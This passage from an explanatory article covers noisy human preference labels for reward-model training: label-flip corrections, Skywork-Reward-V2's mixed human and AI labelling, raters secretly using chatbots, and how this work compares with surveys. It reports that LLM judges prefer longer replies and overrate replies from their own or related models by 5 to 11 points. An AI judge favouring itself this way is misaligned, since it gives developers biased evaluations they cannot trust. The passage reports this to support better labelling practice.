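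Even when the flips are random, the correction can't restore the information lost to bad labels. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the trained chatbot's error is proportional to 1/(1 - 2e). The bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so to offset the flips the developer needs as many extra labels as in the earlier table of random clicks.

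The flip rate is also rarely known. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of e and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, but if the held-out labels come from the same raters, they may contain the same errors. Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating e by choosing a penalty ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(-z) always equals a constant K, where z is the score difference in favour of the correct reply. With random flips, the average penalty becomes

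(1 - e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(-z) = (1 - 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the flips only rescale the penalty and add a constant, so the same model remains the best one. But this does not protect against raters who prefer long or flattering replies.

### Planned AI feedback and secret chatbot use

Some developers combine human and AI labels openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI curated 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People first labelled a small set under strict instructions. Several language models, given the closest human-labelled examples, then labelled similar pairs. After each round, the researchers tested a reward model on the human labels and collected more pairs like those it got wrong.

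After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. For the rest, they used no more human labelling and relied on agreement between models. One of those models, trained only on the human-verified labels, helped determine which of the remaining pairs to keep.

Human filtering made the largest difference. In a test of one round, it raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering pairs with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs at a later stage brought no improvement over the starting model.

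The instructions also mattered. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two replies, as in most rating work, raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Adding notes on what a good answer to each request needed raised the gain to 1.1. The gain reached 3.2 with the full procedure, which required raters to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but could not leave the whole decision to them. Raters were trying to do the job properly in all three conditions, so better tools may sometimes improve labels more than catching cheats does.

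A contractor for another company could lose their job for consulting a chatbot in the same way. The difference is whether the developer knows about it. When AI feedback is planned, the developer chooses the model, pays less for its labels, and can correct for its known faults. The judges in *PRIMEAPE*, for example, chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. Most of the judges it tested for favouritism also overrated replies from their own or a related model, by 5 to 11 percentage points. A developer who knows this can use judges from several companies and have them judge each pair of replies in both orders.

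Secret chatbot use does the most harm in the small set of human labels that a project like Skywork's uses to guide and test everything else. If a chatbot wrote those labels, AI labels with the same bias would look accurate, and the developer would use the AI to label millions more pairs.

### Where feedback work differs from a survey

Pollsters want to know about a population, so they can correct some faults in a sample by weighting. If it contains too few young men, they count each one more heavily. A reward model, however, has to learn which of two particular replies is better. If a careless rater gave the only label on an unusual chemistry question, giving extra weight to careful raters on other questions helps only to the extent that those questions are similar to it.

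A developer can, however, ask someone else to judge the chemistry question again, whereas a pollster cannot replace one person's bogus answer about their own vote by asking another person. The developer can also verify some answers directly by running code, checking a calculation or opening a link. Bai and colleagues' workers often preferred replies with broken links, a mistake that software could have caught without any information about the workers. But developers now use human labels mostly for matters of taste, which cannot be verified this way.

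AI developers can also observe raters for longer than survey researchers can observe respondents. A survey respondent may answer for five minutes and never return, which leaves room for only a few checks, and failing someone over one wrong answer risks excluding an honest person. An AI developer may see thousands of labels from the same rater. It can collect enough known-answer and repeated pairs to judge that person fairly, talk to them about odd results, and move them to subjects they understand. But raters also have time to learn which pairs are checks, so the developer has to keep writing new ones.
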